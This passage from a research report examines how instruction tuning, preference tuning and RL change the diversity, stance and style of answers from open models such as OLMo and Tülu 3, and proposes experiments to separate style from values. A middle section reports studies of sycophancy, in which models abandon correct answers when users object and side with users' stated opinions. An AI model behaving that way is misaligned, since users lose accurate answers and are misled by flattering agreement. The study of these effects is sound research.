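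A model's average stance doesn't show whether its answers converge in opinion. One model might support 25 of 50 proposed car bans every time and oppose the other 25 every time, while another supports each ban in half of its answers. Both support a ban in 50% of their answers, but only the second gives varied opinions on the same ban. Convergence therefore has to be measured across repeated answers to the same question.

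### Measuring wording, content and stance

Karouzos and colleagues measure variety in wording by counting distinct *n-grams*, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. They pool a model's answers to a prompt and compute

$$\text{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left(1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^T\right)},$$

where $U$ is the number of different n-grams, $T$ the total number and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. When $V$ is much larger than $T$, this is close to $U/T$. The final score averages the results for $n$ from 1 to 5.

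To compare content, they use an embedding model, which turns each answer into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two answers is one minus the cosine similarity of their lists. They call the average distance over all pairs of answers *semantic diversity*.

Karouzos and colleagues' closest measure of stance uses a contradiction classifier, which estimates the probabilities that one sentence implies another, that the two contradict each other, and that neither relation holds. For each pair of answers, they subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication and average the result over both directions. If $\bar s$ is the mean of these values over all pairs, the contradiction score is $1-\bar s$. The score is 0 if all the answers imply one another, 1 if they are unrelated, and above 1 if contradiction outweighs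 implication.

These measures can disagree, as three invented answers about the car ban show.

> *Answer E (invented).* Yes, the city should ban cars from its centre, because the air would be cleaner.

> *Answer F (invented).* Certainly. Closing downtown streets to traffic makes sense, since people could breathe less pollution.

> *Answer G (invented).* No, the city should not ban cars from its centre, because the air would be no cleaner.

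| Pair | Distinct words | Likely embedding distance | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and F | 28 of 29 | Small | Same |
| E and G | 16 of 32 | Small | Opposite |
| F and G | 29 of 31 | Fairly small | Opposite |

E and F express the same opinion in entirely different words, while G expresses a conflicting opinion in mostly the same words as E. An embedding model would probably place all three close together because they are about the same ban and the same air. A fall in embedding distance is therefore weak evidence that a model's opinions have converged.

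### Where OLMo 3 loses variety

Karouzos and colleagues applied these measures to 13 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B on 15 tasks, including summaries, maths, stories and contested questions. Each checkpoint answered every prompt 16 times. Two lines of models, Think and Instruct, went through SFT, DPO and RL with verifiable rewards. Think models write out their reasoning before answering, while Instruct models answer directly. The researchers removed the reasoning before measuring the answers.

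In the Think line, SFT removed 62% of the base model's semantic diversity on average, and DPO removed another 4%. In the Instruct line, SFT removed 38% and DPO removed 23%, again as shares of the base model's diversity. The final RL stage added 4% in Think and removed 5% in Instruct, so the two lines ended up close together, with Think keeping 38% of the original diversity and Instruct 34%.

The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the SFT data. Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two similar models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, so it had a narrow range of answers to copy. Instruct's examples came from more sources, including several generations of GPT models.

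DPO also has less variety to remove from a model whose answers already vary little. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 60% of the time and one other answer the rest of the time, so two samples differ 48% of the time. If DPO multiplies the odds of the common answer by 7, two samples differ 16% of the time, a drop of 32 percentage points. If the model instead starts out giving the common answer 95% of the time, the same change reduces how often two samples differ from 9.5% to 1.5%, a drop of 8 points.

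This can't be the whole explanation. In the example, the narrower model loses a larger share of its remaining variety, but in OLMo 3 the narrower model, Think, lost a smaller share. DPO removed about a tenth of Think's remaining variety and more than a third of Instruct's. The preference data may explain some of this difference, since Instruct's also included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT models.

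The comparison has a more serious confound. Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. Average diversity fell from 100% to 38% during Think's SFT, rose to 62% during Instruct's SFT, and fell to 39% during DPO. The 38% loss reported for Instruct at SFT is therefore the net result of a drop during Think's SFT and a partial recovery during Instruct's own. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that this recovery partly reflects retraining a collapsed model. Their results don't show how training the base model directly on Instruct's data would have affected diversity.

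Six further checkpoints, called RL-Zero, were trained directly from the base model using RL with verifiable rewards. They kept 93% of the base model's semantic diversity on average, so this kind of training doesn't necessarily make answers uniform. It also improved answers much less than the training used for the final Think and Instruct models. On story writing, a judge model preferred RL-Zero's answers to the base model's only about half the time, compared with 97% for the final Think and Instruct models.

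The researchers made the Think models answer without reasoning first, to test whether reasoning was responsible for the loss of diversity. They report that diversity did not recover on any task. Their results support this for contested questions, where the final model's embedding distance rose only from 0.091 to 0.102, but not for summaries of Reddit posts, where it doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also became much worse, so some of the added variety may have been errors.

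### Answers to contested questions

For contested questions, Karouzos and colleagues used 500 prompts from PRISM, the collection of value-related questions that Bhatia and colleagues also used. Semantic diversity fell by 78% in both lines. The effective number of different answers, a related measure calculated from embedding distances, fell from 4.6 to 1.6 out of 16. Diversity also fell on other kinds of prompts, including by 80% for Think on one set of news summaries.

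| Checkpoint | Trained from | Embedding distance | Contradiction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | | 0.408 | 1.09 |
| Think, SFT | Base | 0.100 | 1.04 |
| Think, DPO | Think, SFT | 0.089 | 1.07 |
| Think, final | Think, DPO | 0.091 | 1.04 |
| Instruct, SFT | Think, SFT | 0.141 | 0.93 |
| Instruct, DPO | Instruct, SFT | 0.096 | 0.97 |
| Instruct, final | Instruct, DPO | 0.090 | 0.95 |

Think's answers became much more similar in content but still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed. Instruct's score fell below 1, which the researchers interpret as a narrowing of both form and stance. If they are right, stance narrowed during SFT, which made Instruct's answers less contradictory but more varied by embedding distance. DPO then made the answers more contradictory and less varied.

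Karouzos and colleagues warn that they can't tell whether Think's contradictions reflect several genuine positions or incoherence. A model that takes different sides in different answers could get the same score as one that gets its facts wrong in different ways. They also distinguish the spread of a model's answers from the range of perspectives those answers represent. A model's answers could vary a great deal and still leave out a viewpoint.

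The contradiction score is also hard to interpret because evenly divided opinions and unrelated sentences produce almost the same score. Suppose that 16 one-sentence answers split evenly between yes and no, and that the classifier makes no mistakes. Of the 120 pairs, 64 contradict each other and 56 agree, which gives a score of 1.07. Sixteen unrelated answers would score 1.00. The classifier compares sentences by position, the first with the first and so on, and answers to these prompts averaged over 700 words, so most of the sentence pairs were probably unrelated. A score near 1 is therefore weak evidence of how often the answers took opposite sides. The base model's 1.09 is higher than any split between yes and no could produce, which suggests that the classifier was also detecting other kinds of contradiction.

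Some of the base model's diversity may not have been worth keeping. On tasks with checkable answers, the researchers measured diversity again among correct answers only. For one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss of diversity remained, so training had mostly removed errors. For instructions with checkable requirements, 83% of it remained. No such check exists for contested questions, but a judge model preferred the final Think and Instruct answers to the base model's more than 90% of the time. The base model's 16 answers may have differed partly because some barely addressed the question.

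Wording appeared to become more varied. On the PRISM prompts, the distinct n-gram score rose from 0.24 in the base model to at least 0.70 in both final models. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that post-trained models express the same content in varied language. But the score pools all 16 answers, so repetition within one answer lowers it just as much as repetition between answers. Base models often fall into loops when sampled at a low temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. The base model scored 0.38 at its recommended, higher temperature. Part of the apparent gain may therefore come from less repetition within each answer.

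### Two measures of predictability in OLMo 2

Two other studies measure how predictable a model's answers are, without separating wording, content and stance. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, have a separate base model, Qwen2.5-3B, read ten answers to a prompt one after another. If the answers are alike, the first nine make the tenth easy to predict. Their diversity score is

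$$D = C \times a_n, \qquad C = 2^{-\bar h},$$

where $a_n$ is the *conditional surprise* of the last answer, in bits per byte of text, averaged over 25 random orders. The average surprise of the answers when read separately is $\bar h$, so $C$ lowers the score of incoherent text. On sets of answers written by people to be either varied or repetitive, this score told the two apart somewhat less accurately than embedding distance did.

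Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the tested model's own probabilities. Their *branching factor* is

$$B = \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{N}H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)\Big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, or total uncertainty, of an answer of $N$ tokens to prompt $x$. A branching factor of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step.

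The table compares the stage results of all three studies. The percentages for Khoriaty and colleagues are calculated from their average scores, as shares of the base model's score.

| Study and prompts | Model | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues, 15 tasks | OLMo 3 7B Think | −62% | −4% | +4% |
| Karouzos and colleagues, 15 tasks | OLMo 3 7B Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% |
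| Khoriaty and colleagues, 150 general prompts | OLMo 2 7B | −32% | −9% | −1% |
| Khoriaty and colleagues, 39 prompts from a novelty test | OLMo 2 7B | −23% | −12% | −2% |
| Yang and colleagues, stories | OLMo 2 7B | −42.3% | −20.5% | not measured |
| Yang and colleagues, stories | OLMo 2 13B | −14.9% | −25.6% | not measured |

In each study, OLMo 2 7B lost more variety at SFT than at DPO, even though the measures and prompts differed. The 13B model lost more at DPO, although on only one kind of task. Yang and colleagues conclude that the effect of each stage depends on the model's size and training recipe.

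They also tested a separate set of public checkpoints on the same story task. SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO and PPO each lowered it further to 2.17. Iterative DPO preserved more variety, and they suggest this is because it trains on the model's own updated answers. PPO does this too but narrowed the model as much as ordinary DPO did, so the explanation is incomplete.

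Khoriaty and colleagues report that distinct n-grams and embedding distance showed the same loss as their own score, whereas distinct n-grams rose in OLMo 3. They sampled at a higher temperature, stopped each answer after 100 tokens and cut the answers to each prompt to equal length, which leaves less room for repetitive loops. The difference supports the idea that repetition lowered the OLMo 3 base model's score.

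Neither of these studies used a set of contested questions, and their measures would hardly register a change of opinion anyway. Suppose that a model writes 200-token answers, supports a car ban half the time and has a branching factor of 2. If training makes it support the ban every time but leaves its answers otherwise as varied as before, the total entropy falls by $\ln 2$, and the branching factor becomes

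$$2\,e^{-(\ln 2)/200} \approx 1.993.$$

The model has lost all its variety of stance, but the measure has fallen by only about a third of one percent.

Large falls in the branching factor can instead come from style. Yang and colleagues repeated Fei and colleagues' experiment with the base version of Llama 3 70B, and the branching factor dropped after the small tuned model inserted words early in the answer. They propose that stylistic words such as "Sure" lead the model into predictable text that it could already write. A single early word can also determine which position the answer takes, so the experiment doesn't rule out a change of opinion.

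### Preference tuning and uniform opinions

These results don't support the claim that preference tuning itself makes a model's opinions uniform. In five of the six comparisons in the table, more variety disappeared by the end of SFT than during DPO. For both OLMo 3 lines on the PRISM prompts, SFT accounted for most of the loss of semantic diversity, and DPO slightly raised the contradiction score.

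But preference tuning can still make opinions uniform. The contradiction score is too crude to rule out that positions are lost during DPO, and all the OLMo results depend on particular preference data. DPO on pairs that lean towards one side can amplify a majority opinion, as it did in Liu and colleagues' survey experiments. The claim that preference tuning makes opinions uniform is easier to defend when limited to such data.

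## How to test which stage changed style and which changed values

The simplest way to find out what a training stage changed is to give the same prompts to the checkpoints before and after it. If the SFT checkpoint writes lists where the base model didn't, instruction tuning seems to have changed the style. If the DPO checkpoint then takes a different side on immigration from the SFT checkpoint, preference tuning seems to have changed the values.

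This test has four problems. Base models need a different kind of prompt, and the chat format itself alters the answers. Each stage also changes both the data and the algorithm, and a judge that classifies stances may react to style. Rewriting experiments can show whether the judge does so, but only new training runs can separate the effects of the data from those of the algorithm.

### Comparing released checkpoints

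Several open releases include the checkpoints that the test needs.

| Model | Checkpoints after the base model | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | SFT, DPO, final (RL) | |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | SFT, DPO, final (RL) | Writes out its reasoning before the answer |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | SFT, DPO, final (RL) | SFT began from the Think SFT checkpoint |
| OLMo 3 7B RL-Zero | RL only | No SFT or DPO |
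| Tülu 3 8B | SFT, DPO, final (RL) | The base model is Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data are not public |

Ettinger and colleagues also released the data and training code for every stage of OLMo 3. OLMo 2 comes in larger sizes too, but according to its technical report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers chose the 32-billion-parameter version's training settings separately, so a difference between sizes could come from those settings.

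Comparing training stages requires knowing which checkpoint each model was trained from. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between models, compares a base, an SFT and an "aligned" checkpoint from each of seven model lines. For OLMo 3 it uses the Instruct SFT checkpoint, so the step from the base model covers two rounds of SFT. Four of the "aligned" checkpoints come from DPO, and the other three come from various kinds of reinforcement learning.

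Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran the checkpoint comparison for sycophancy in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and a smaller open model, SmolLM3. One test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. Another measured how often it sided with an opinion the user had stated. A third scored the model's advice on whether it validated the user, avoided direct guidance and accepted the user's assumptions. The table gives the scores for two of the models, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

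| Test | Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Validating or indirect advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

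Yang and colleagues conclude that preference tuning is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, because every SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-tuned checkpoint. But that percentage doesn't show what SFT changed. On the first test, the base models scored higher than any later checkpoint, so SFT reduced the behaviour. On the second, OLMo 3's largest increase came in the final RL stage. On the third, the largest increases came at SFT, but that test measures how much the model validates the user, which is partly a matter of style.

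In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) also measured how often a model gave up a correct answer, but reached a different conclusion about OLMo 3, for which the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. For the released Tülu 3 checkpoints, the rate fell slightly at DPO, which agrees with Yang and colleagues.

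OLMo 3's rate of giving in had less room to rise on the other test, but that doesn't fully explain the smaller increase there. Going from 12% to 32% multiplies the odds of giving in by about 3.5. The same factor would have raised 60.5% to about 84%, but Yang and colleagues found 63.8%.

Blank and colleagues tested for sycophancy with multiple-choice questions, told the model to reply with only the answer, and objected with short remarks such as "Are you sure?" Yang and colleagues used maths and medical questions, and had another model write four increasingly forceful rebuttals. Even a small change in the objection can matter, since every model gave in more often when Blank and colleagues' objections named a particular wrong answer. A claim about which stage made a model sycophantic may therefore hold for one test but not another.

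### Prompts for base models

A chat template is a fixed set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's answer. Base models have usually had little training with these markers, so researchers prompt them differently. Bhatia and colleagues added the word "Response:" after each question. For the advice test, Yang and colleagues gave the base models a plain question-and-answer prompt and scored only the coherent answers. The measured difference between a base model and its SFT checkpoint can therefore reflect the change of prompt and, in some studies, a change in which answers are scored, as well as the effect of training.

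The chat template can also change the answers of a model trained with it. Karouzos and colleagues cite 2025 work by Yun and colleagues in which chat templates reduced the variety of models' answers.

A researcher can estimate the effect of the prompt format by testing the SFT checkpoint with both a plain prompt and the chat template. Suppose the base model supports car bans in 30% of its answers to the plain prompt, and the SFT checkpoint does so in 40% with the plain prompt and 55% with the template. Training then raises support by 10 points with the prompt unchanged, and switching to the template adds another 15. Those 15 points are still partly a result of training, because the model learned how to respond to the template during SFT. But a researcher who compared only the 30% and 55% figures would not see that part of the rise depends on the format.

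Another way around the problem is to compare the probabilities each checkpoint gives to a fixed set of answers, so the base model doesn't have to write anything. These probabilities don't always match what the model writes. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), a study of brand preferences, found that the two agreed closely in most cases but not for OLMo 3 7B after DPO. During DPO, the shift in the model's preferences grew from 37% to 51% when measured by probabilities, but only from 34% to 36% when measured by the brands it picked in sampled answers. The shift in sampled answers then reached 42% after RL.

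*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2026) compared the values that five models expressed in short and long answers and found only a weak correlation. A comparison of training stages should therefore include answers of the length that users see, even if it also uses questions with fixed options.

### Changing the data while keeping the algorithm

Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the preference data for OLMo 3 Instruct to encourage concise answers. If the DPO checkpoint writes shorter answers than it otherwise would, that reflects this choice about the data and is weak evidence about DPO in general.

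Blank and colleagues tested the effect of the preference data by changing it and repeating DPO. In about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the chosen answer comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. In their test, the larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. After DPO on these pairs alone, the trained model gave in 35% of the time, compared with 12% for the SFT checkpoint. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected labels, the rate fell to 0.6%. They also regenerated the answers in Tülu 3's preference data with the same two Qwen models and repeated DPO. The retrained Tülu gave in more than twice as often as its SFT checkpoint, even though the official DPO stage had slightly reduced the rate.

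These results are strong evidence that the data determined the direction of the change, since the algorithm and the starting checkpoint stayed the same.

The preference pairs didn't look sycophantic. A judge model found that 5.9% of the chosen answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones agreed with a position in the prompt. When only one of the two answers accepted a false premise, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. Counting visible agreement would therefore have predicted the wrong result. Removing the 60,000 pairs that Xiao and Aranguri's tracing method ranked highest left the sycophancy rate about as high as before.

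Blank and colleagues attribute the effect to differences between the two teacher models that wrote the answers. If one teacher writes every chosen answer and the other writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is the log-ratio of the probabilities the two teachers assign to an answer. Training a student model on this reward could pass on any habit that distinguishes the teachers. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the log-ratio of their sycophancy rates predicted the student's rate with an $R^2$ of 0.76.

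However, each pair of teachers came from one model family, and larger models tended to be more sycophantic, so the students may have learned something else that comes with size, such as a readiness to revise an answer on request. Teachers of equal size and ability but different sycophancy would provide a better test. Some habits also don't transfer. *How Language Models Learn Taste* found no clear shift towards Qwen3-32B's favourite brands in OLMo models trained with DPO on data of this kind.

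Yang and colleagues measured how strongly each dataset activated a direction for sycophancy inside the model. They found that the average was similar for SFT and preference data on two of the three models. Because the SFT datasets were far larger, they suggest that exposure to sycophancy is greatest during SFT. But an average is a poor measure of what a model learns from preference data, because whatever both answers in a pair share cancels out. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by basing their predictions on the difference between the two answers.

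### Testing the judge by rewriting answers

Researchers can count most features of style, such as words, headings and bullet points, without a judge. Measuring stance usually requires one, and a judge's overall accuracy doesn't show whether its errors depend on style. Suppose Bhatia and colleagues' judge made its few errors mostly by labelling long answers supportive when they weren't. A training stage that made answers longer would then appear to increase support.

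Two kinds of rewriting can test for this. The first changes an answer's style but not its stance, for example by turning the earlier prose answer in favour of a car ban into a list. The judge's label should stay the same. The second keeps the style and changes the stance, so that "Yes, it should" becomes "No, it should not", with the argument adjusted to fit. The label should change by about as much for lists as for prose.

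The judge under test can't also decide whether a rewrite preserved the stance, because its own bias would affect that decision. People need to check a sample of the rewrites without knowing which version is the original. They should look especially for lost qualifications, such as a "probably" that disappears when a sentence becomes a bullet point.

### Rewriting twice

A language model asked to change one feature often changes others. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a correction for this while studying what reward models reward. Write $R(y)$ for the score of an answer $y$, and $\text{Re}(y,w)$ for a rewrite that gives the answer the feature ($w=1$) or removes it ($w=0$). For an answer that starts with the feature, the obvious estimate of its effect is

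$$R(y)-R(\text{Re}(y,0)).$$

The original has no rewriting errors and the rewrite does, so the estimate mixes the feature with those errors. RATE instead compares the rewrite with a second rewrite that restores the feature:

$$R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-R(\text{Re}(y,0)).$$

Both texts have now been through the rewriter. If it tends to tidy punctuation, it has done so in both, and the effect cancels out. For answers that start without the feature, the method adds it and then removes it. Averaging over all the answers gives the feature's estimated effect.

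The researchers tested this on a feature that should not affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with one. In one example, the original review began with "It", was full of typos and scored −7.6. The first rewrite began with a consonant and the second began with "It" again. Both had no typos and scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2, which is a penalty for typos, while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the researchers added typos, while RATE, which uses two rewrites, stayed close to zero.

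For real reward models, RATE estimated much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of the average scores of long and short answers. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. But they tested only a few reward models, and other experiments with matched answers have found strong preferences for some kinds of formatting.

The cancellation works only if the rewriter's errors are similar in both directions and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature.

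A stance judge can be tested in the same way, because the method works with anything that turns a text into a number. Reber and colleagues used a classifier of positive and negative reviews in one of their tests. Applying double rewriting to stance judges is this report's proposal, and the first assumption could easily fail. For example, the rewriter might add a cautious phrase whenever it argues against a car ban but not when it argues for one. If the phrase lowers the judge's confidence by five points, that error remains, because the phrase appears in only one of the two rewritten texts. Changing only the layout is safer, since a rewriter is less likely to treat lists and prose differently.

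### Separating style, value and their interaction

Restyled answers can also show how much of a measured change between two checkpoints comes from style. Let $J$ be the average support that a judge finds. Its first index is 0 for the SFT checkpoint's style and 1 for the DPO checkpoint's style, and its second index does the same for content. To get $J_{10}$, a rewriter puts the SFT checkpoint's answers into the DPO checkpoint's style. To get $J_{01}$, it puts the DPO checkpoint's answers into the SFT checkpoint's style. The other two averages come from rewriting each checkpoint's answers into the other style and back, as in RATE. The total change is then

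$$J_{11}-J_{00}=\underbrace{(J_{10}-J_{00})}_{\text{style}}+\underbrace{(J_{01}-J_{00})}_{\text{value}}+\underbrace{(J_{11}-J_{10}-J_{01}+J_{00})}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

For example, suppose the judge gives these averages (the numbers are invented):

| | SFT checkpoint's content | DPO checkpoint's content |
|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint's style | 40% | 52% |
| DPO checkpoint's style | 46% | 64% |

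Measured support has risen by 24 points. The style effect is 46 − 40 = 6 points, the value effect is 52 − 40 = 12 points, and the interaction is 64 − 46 − 52 + 40 = 6 points.

A judge that responded only to stance would give each checkpoint's answers the same figure in both rows. This judge gives higher figures for support when answers are in the DPO checkpoint's style, by 6 points for the SFT checkpoint's answers and 12 points for the DPO checkpoint's. The content has probably also become more supportive, since the figure rises from the SFT checkpoint's answers to the DPO checkpoint's in both rows, by 12 points in the SFT style and 18 in the DPO style. The six-point difference between those rises is an interaction that no calculation can assign to style or value alone, so researchers should report it separately.

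The "value" term covers everything that remains after restyling, including the choice of arguments and any factual errors. A comparison of the original and twice-rewritten answers is also worth reporting. If support rises by 24 points in the rewritten answers but by 35 in the originals, the rewriter has removed something the judge was responding to.

The same formula works for people's votes or a reward model's scores. A style effect in people's votes isn't necessarily an error, because readers may prefer the layout. Here the researcher changes the style directly, whereas style control adjusts for features that already vary in the data.

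### Four preference datasets

Researchers could separate the effect of a training stage from the effect of its data, which better measurement alone can't do, by training four copies of one SFT checkpoint, each on a different preference dataset. The datasets would use the same prompts and vary only in what distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one.

The starting checkpoint should pick up as few values as possible from its tuning data. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) made such checkpoints from Tülu 3's instruction data. A judge model examined 50,000 examples and removed any relevant to at least one of 66 values. The researchers then trained on 19,748 of the remaining examples, chosen to resemble the original mixture of sources. These checkpoints may still not be neutral, because such filters often fail to remove a trait, as Google DeepMind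 found with Gemini.

For each contested question, one language model would write four answers, a supportive list, a supportive prose answer, an opposing list and an opposing prose answer. They should be about the same length and use similar arguments. The four datasets then pair them as follows:

- **Style only.** The list is the favoured answer and the prose the other one, with the same stance. Both are supportive in half of the pairs and opposing in the other half.
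- **Stance only.** The supportive answer is favoured over the opposing one. Both are lists in half of the pairs and prose in the other half.
- **Both.** A supportive list is favoured over an opposing prose answer.
- **Neither.** The two answers are paraphrases with the same layout and stance, and the label is random.

The last dataset shows what DPO does to the model even when the labels carry no information. Using a single writer matters because Blank and colleagues' pairs changed the model's behaviour in ways that no visible difference in agreement could explain.

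The favoured answer should win most pairs but not all. If it always won, training could push the share of answers with lists or support close to 100%, and small side effects would be hard to compare. With a win rate of 75%, the Bradley-Terry lead is $\ln 3$, and with $\beta=0.5$ the closed form multiplies the odds of the favoured feature by $3^{1/0.5}=9$. A checkpoint that wrote lists in 20% of its answers would then write them in 69%. Real training may fall short of this target.

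Even training on the style-only pairs should raise support somewhat if the starting checkpoint's lists are more supportive than its prose. In the earlier example, 80% of lists and 50% of prose answers were supportive, so increasing the share of lists from 20% to 69% would raise overall support from 56% to about 71%. If support rose to 71%, that would mean only that the model was writing lists more often, while a rise to 85% would mean that training on layout had also changed the stances within lists or prose. The prediction has to be calculated for each question and then averaged, because a model may write lists more often on topics where it is already supportive.

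The dataset that changes both features shows which one the model learns more readily, but not which one the labels depend on, because it fixes only the sum of their effects. If the model uses many more lists after training but its support for the stance hardly changes, it has learned the layout but little of the stance.

After each training run, researchers would count lists and other style features in the model's answers to new questions, and measure stance with a judge they had already tested on rewritten answers. They should also ask the model for a one-sentence recommendation, which leaves little room for formatting. Each dataset needs several runs with different random seeds. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of four points, five runs per dataset give a standard error of about 2.5 points for the difference between two datasets. Differences of less than about five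 points would be uncertain.

### The same content taught by SFT

To compare the algorithms, researchers would also train the starting checkpoint by SFT on the chosen answers in each dataset. When Blank and colleagues did this with OLMo 3's preference data, SFT increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Six other methods that learn from both chosen and rejected answers increased it at least as much as DPO. This suggests that the contrast between chosen and rejected answers contributed more to the increase than the chosen answers did.

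The four datasets need an adjustment to make this comparison fair. In the style-only pairs, half of the winning answers support the proposal and half oppose it. This split doesn't affect DPO, because both answers in a pair share a stance, but SFT trains the model to reproduce it. A checkpoint that supported 80% of proposals would move towards 50%, and the shift would look like an effect of learning to use lists. The demonstrations that teach layout should therefore support proposals at the starting checkpoint's own rate, and those that teach stance should use lists at its own rate.

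The test also needs to account for learning rates, since they differed greatly between methods in earlier studies. One solution is to run each method at several learning rates, then compare models with the same Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting checkpoint.

### Reversing the stages

A checkpoint at the end of a pipeline reflects every earlier stage, which is why Liu and colleagues compared five training paths. A simple version for stance would use opposite content for instruction tuning and preference tuning. The starting checkpoint would support half of the proposals. The instruction-tuning demonstrations would oppose them 75% of the time, and the preference pairs would favour support in 75% of cases.

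If SFT comes first, support falls to 25%, the rate in the demonstrations. DPO then multiplies the odds of support by nine, from 1:3 to 3:1, which raises support to 75%. If DPO comes first, support rises to 90%, and SFT then lowers it to 25%. In both cases, the last stage determines the majority position, assuming that both objectives reach their exact solutions.

Released models can't replace this experiment. *Represented but misread* includes Apertus 1.5, which went through RL before DPO, but that model also differs from OLMo 3 in pretraining and all of its tuning data.

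### What each hypothesis predicts

The next table uses strict versions of the simple and instruction-tuning hypotheses, and the version of the data hypothesis that accounts for the limits of each objective. "As calculated" means the side effect expected from the starting checkpoint's mix of styles and stances.

| Training | Simple hypothesis | Instruction-tuning hypothesis | Data hypothesis | Sign that style and value can't be separated |
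|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, style only | No change | No change | More lists; support as calculated | Support changes much more than calculated |
| DPO, stance only | More support | No change | More support; lists as calculated | Lists change much more than calculated |
| DPO, both | More support | No change | More lists, more support or both | None, because the data combine them |
| DPO, neither | No change | No change | No change | None; any change is a side effect of training |
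| SFT on lists | More lists | More lists | More lists | Support changes much more than calculated |
| SFT on supportive answers | No change in support | More support | More support | Lists change much more than calculated |
| Opposing SFT, then supportive DPO | Mostly support | Mostly opposition | Mostly support | None |
| Supportive DPO, then opposing SFT | Mostly support | Mostly opposition | Mostly opposition | None |

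The last two rows separate the hypotheses most clearly. The simple hypothesis predicts support and the instruction-tuning hypothesis predicts opposition, whichever stage comes last. Only the data hypothesis predicts that reversing the order of the stages will reverse the result.

An unexpected change in stance would show that style and value are inseparable only if it appeared across seeds, exceeded the change from the uninformative pairs, and remained when the model gave a one-sentence recommendation. Reversing the labels so that prose is favoured should also reverse the change. If all of this held for several layouts and topics, style and position would be linked in the model, and developers couldn't train one without affecting the other. If it held only for lists, the link might be specific to how people and models use lists.

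### Published parts of the design

Researchers have already run several parts of this design, usually for another purpose. Bhatia and colleagues' opposite-sided pairs come close to the stance-only dataset, but they did not match the two answers in each pair for style. The reward-model experiments in *From Lists to Emojis* come close to the style-only dataset, but they measured formatting, not stance. Liu and colleagues' training paths cover the algorithm comparison and the reversed order, but with option numbers instead of written answers.

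The remaining parts are a proposal: the split between style, value and interaction for two checkpoints, the four matched datasets trained from one starting checkpoint, and the calculation of expected side effects. The training runs are feasible on open models. Ai2 describes the same kind of intervention, in which Goodfire's researchers changed one component of OLMo's pipeline and compared the result with the official checkpoints.

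### Closed models

Only the developer can compare the stages of a closed model, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini. The SFT-only and released models had similar safety scores, but this shows only the net effect of the later stages. Two of those stages could have had opposite effects that cancelled out, as SFT and DPO moved OLMo 3's safety-related values in opposite directions. The comparison also covered only safety behaviour, not style.

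Outsiders can still test whether a finished model's style and stance are linked. They can ask the same contested question several times, requesting the answer in prose, as a list or in one sentence, and see whether the recommendation changes. They can check their judge by rewriting the answers, which requires only the text. They can also compare two successive versions of a model and divide the change into style, value and interaction, though anything the developer altered between the versions could be the cause.

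Customers could also train a company's model on the four datasets if the company lets them fine-tune it. The results would show how the finished model responds to new preference data, but not which stage produced its existing style and values.
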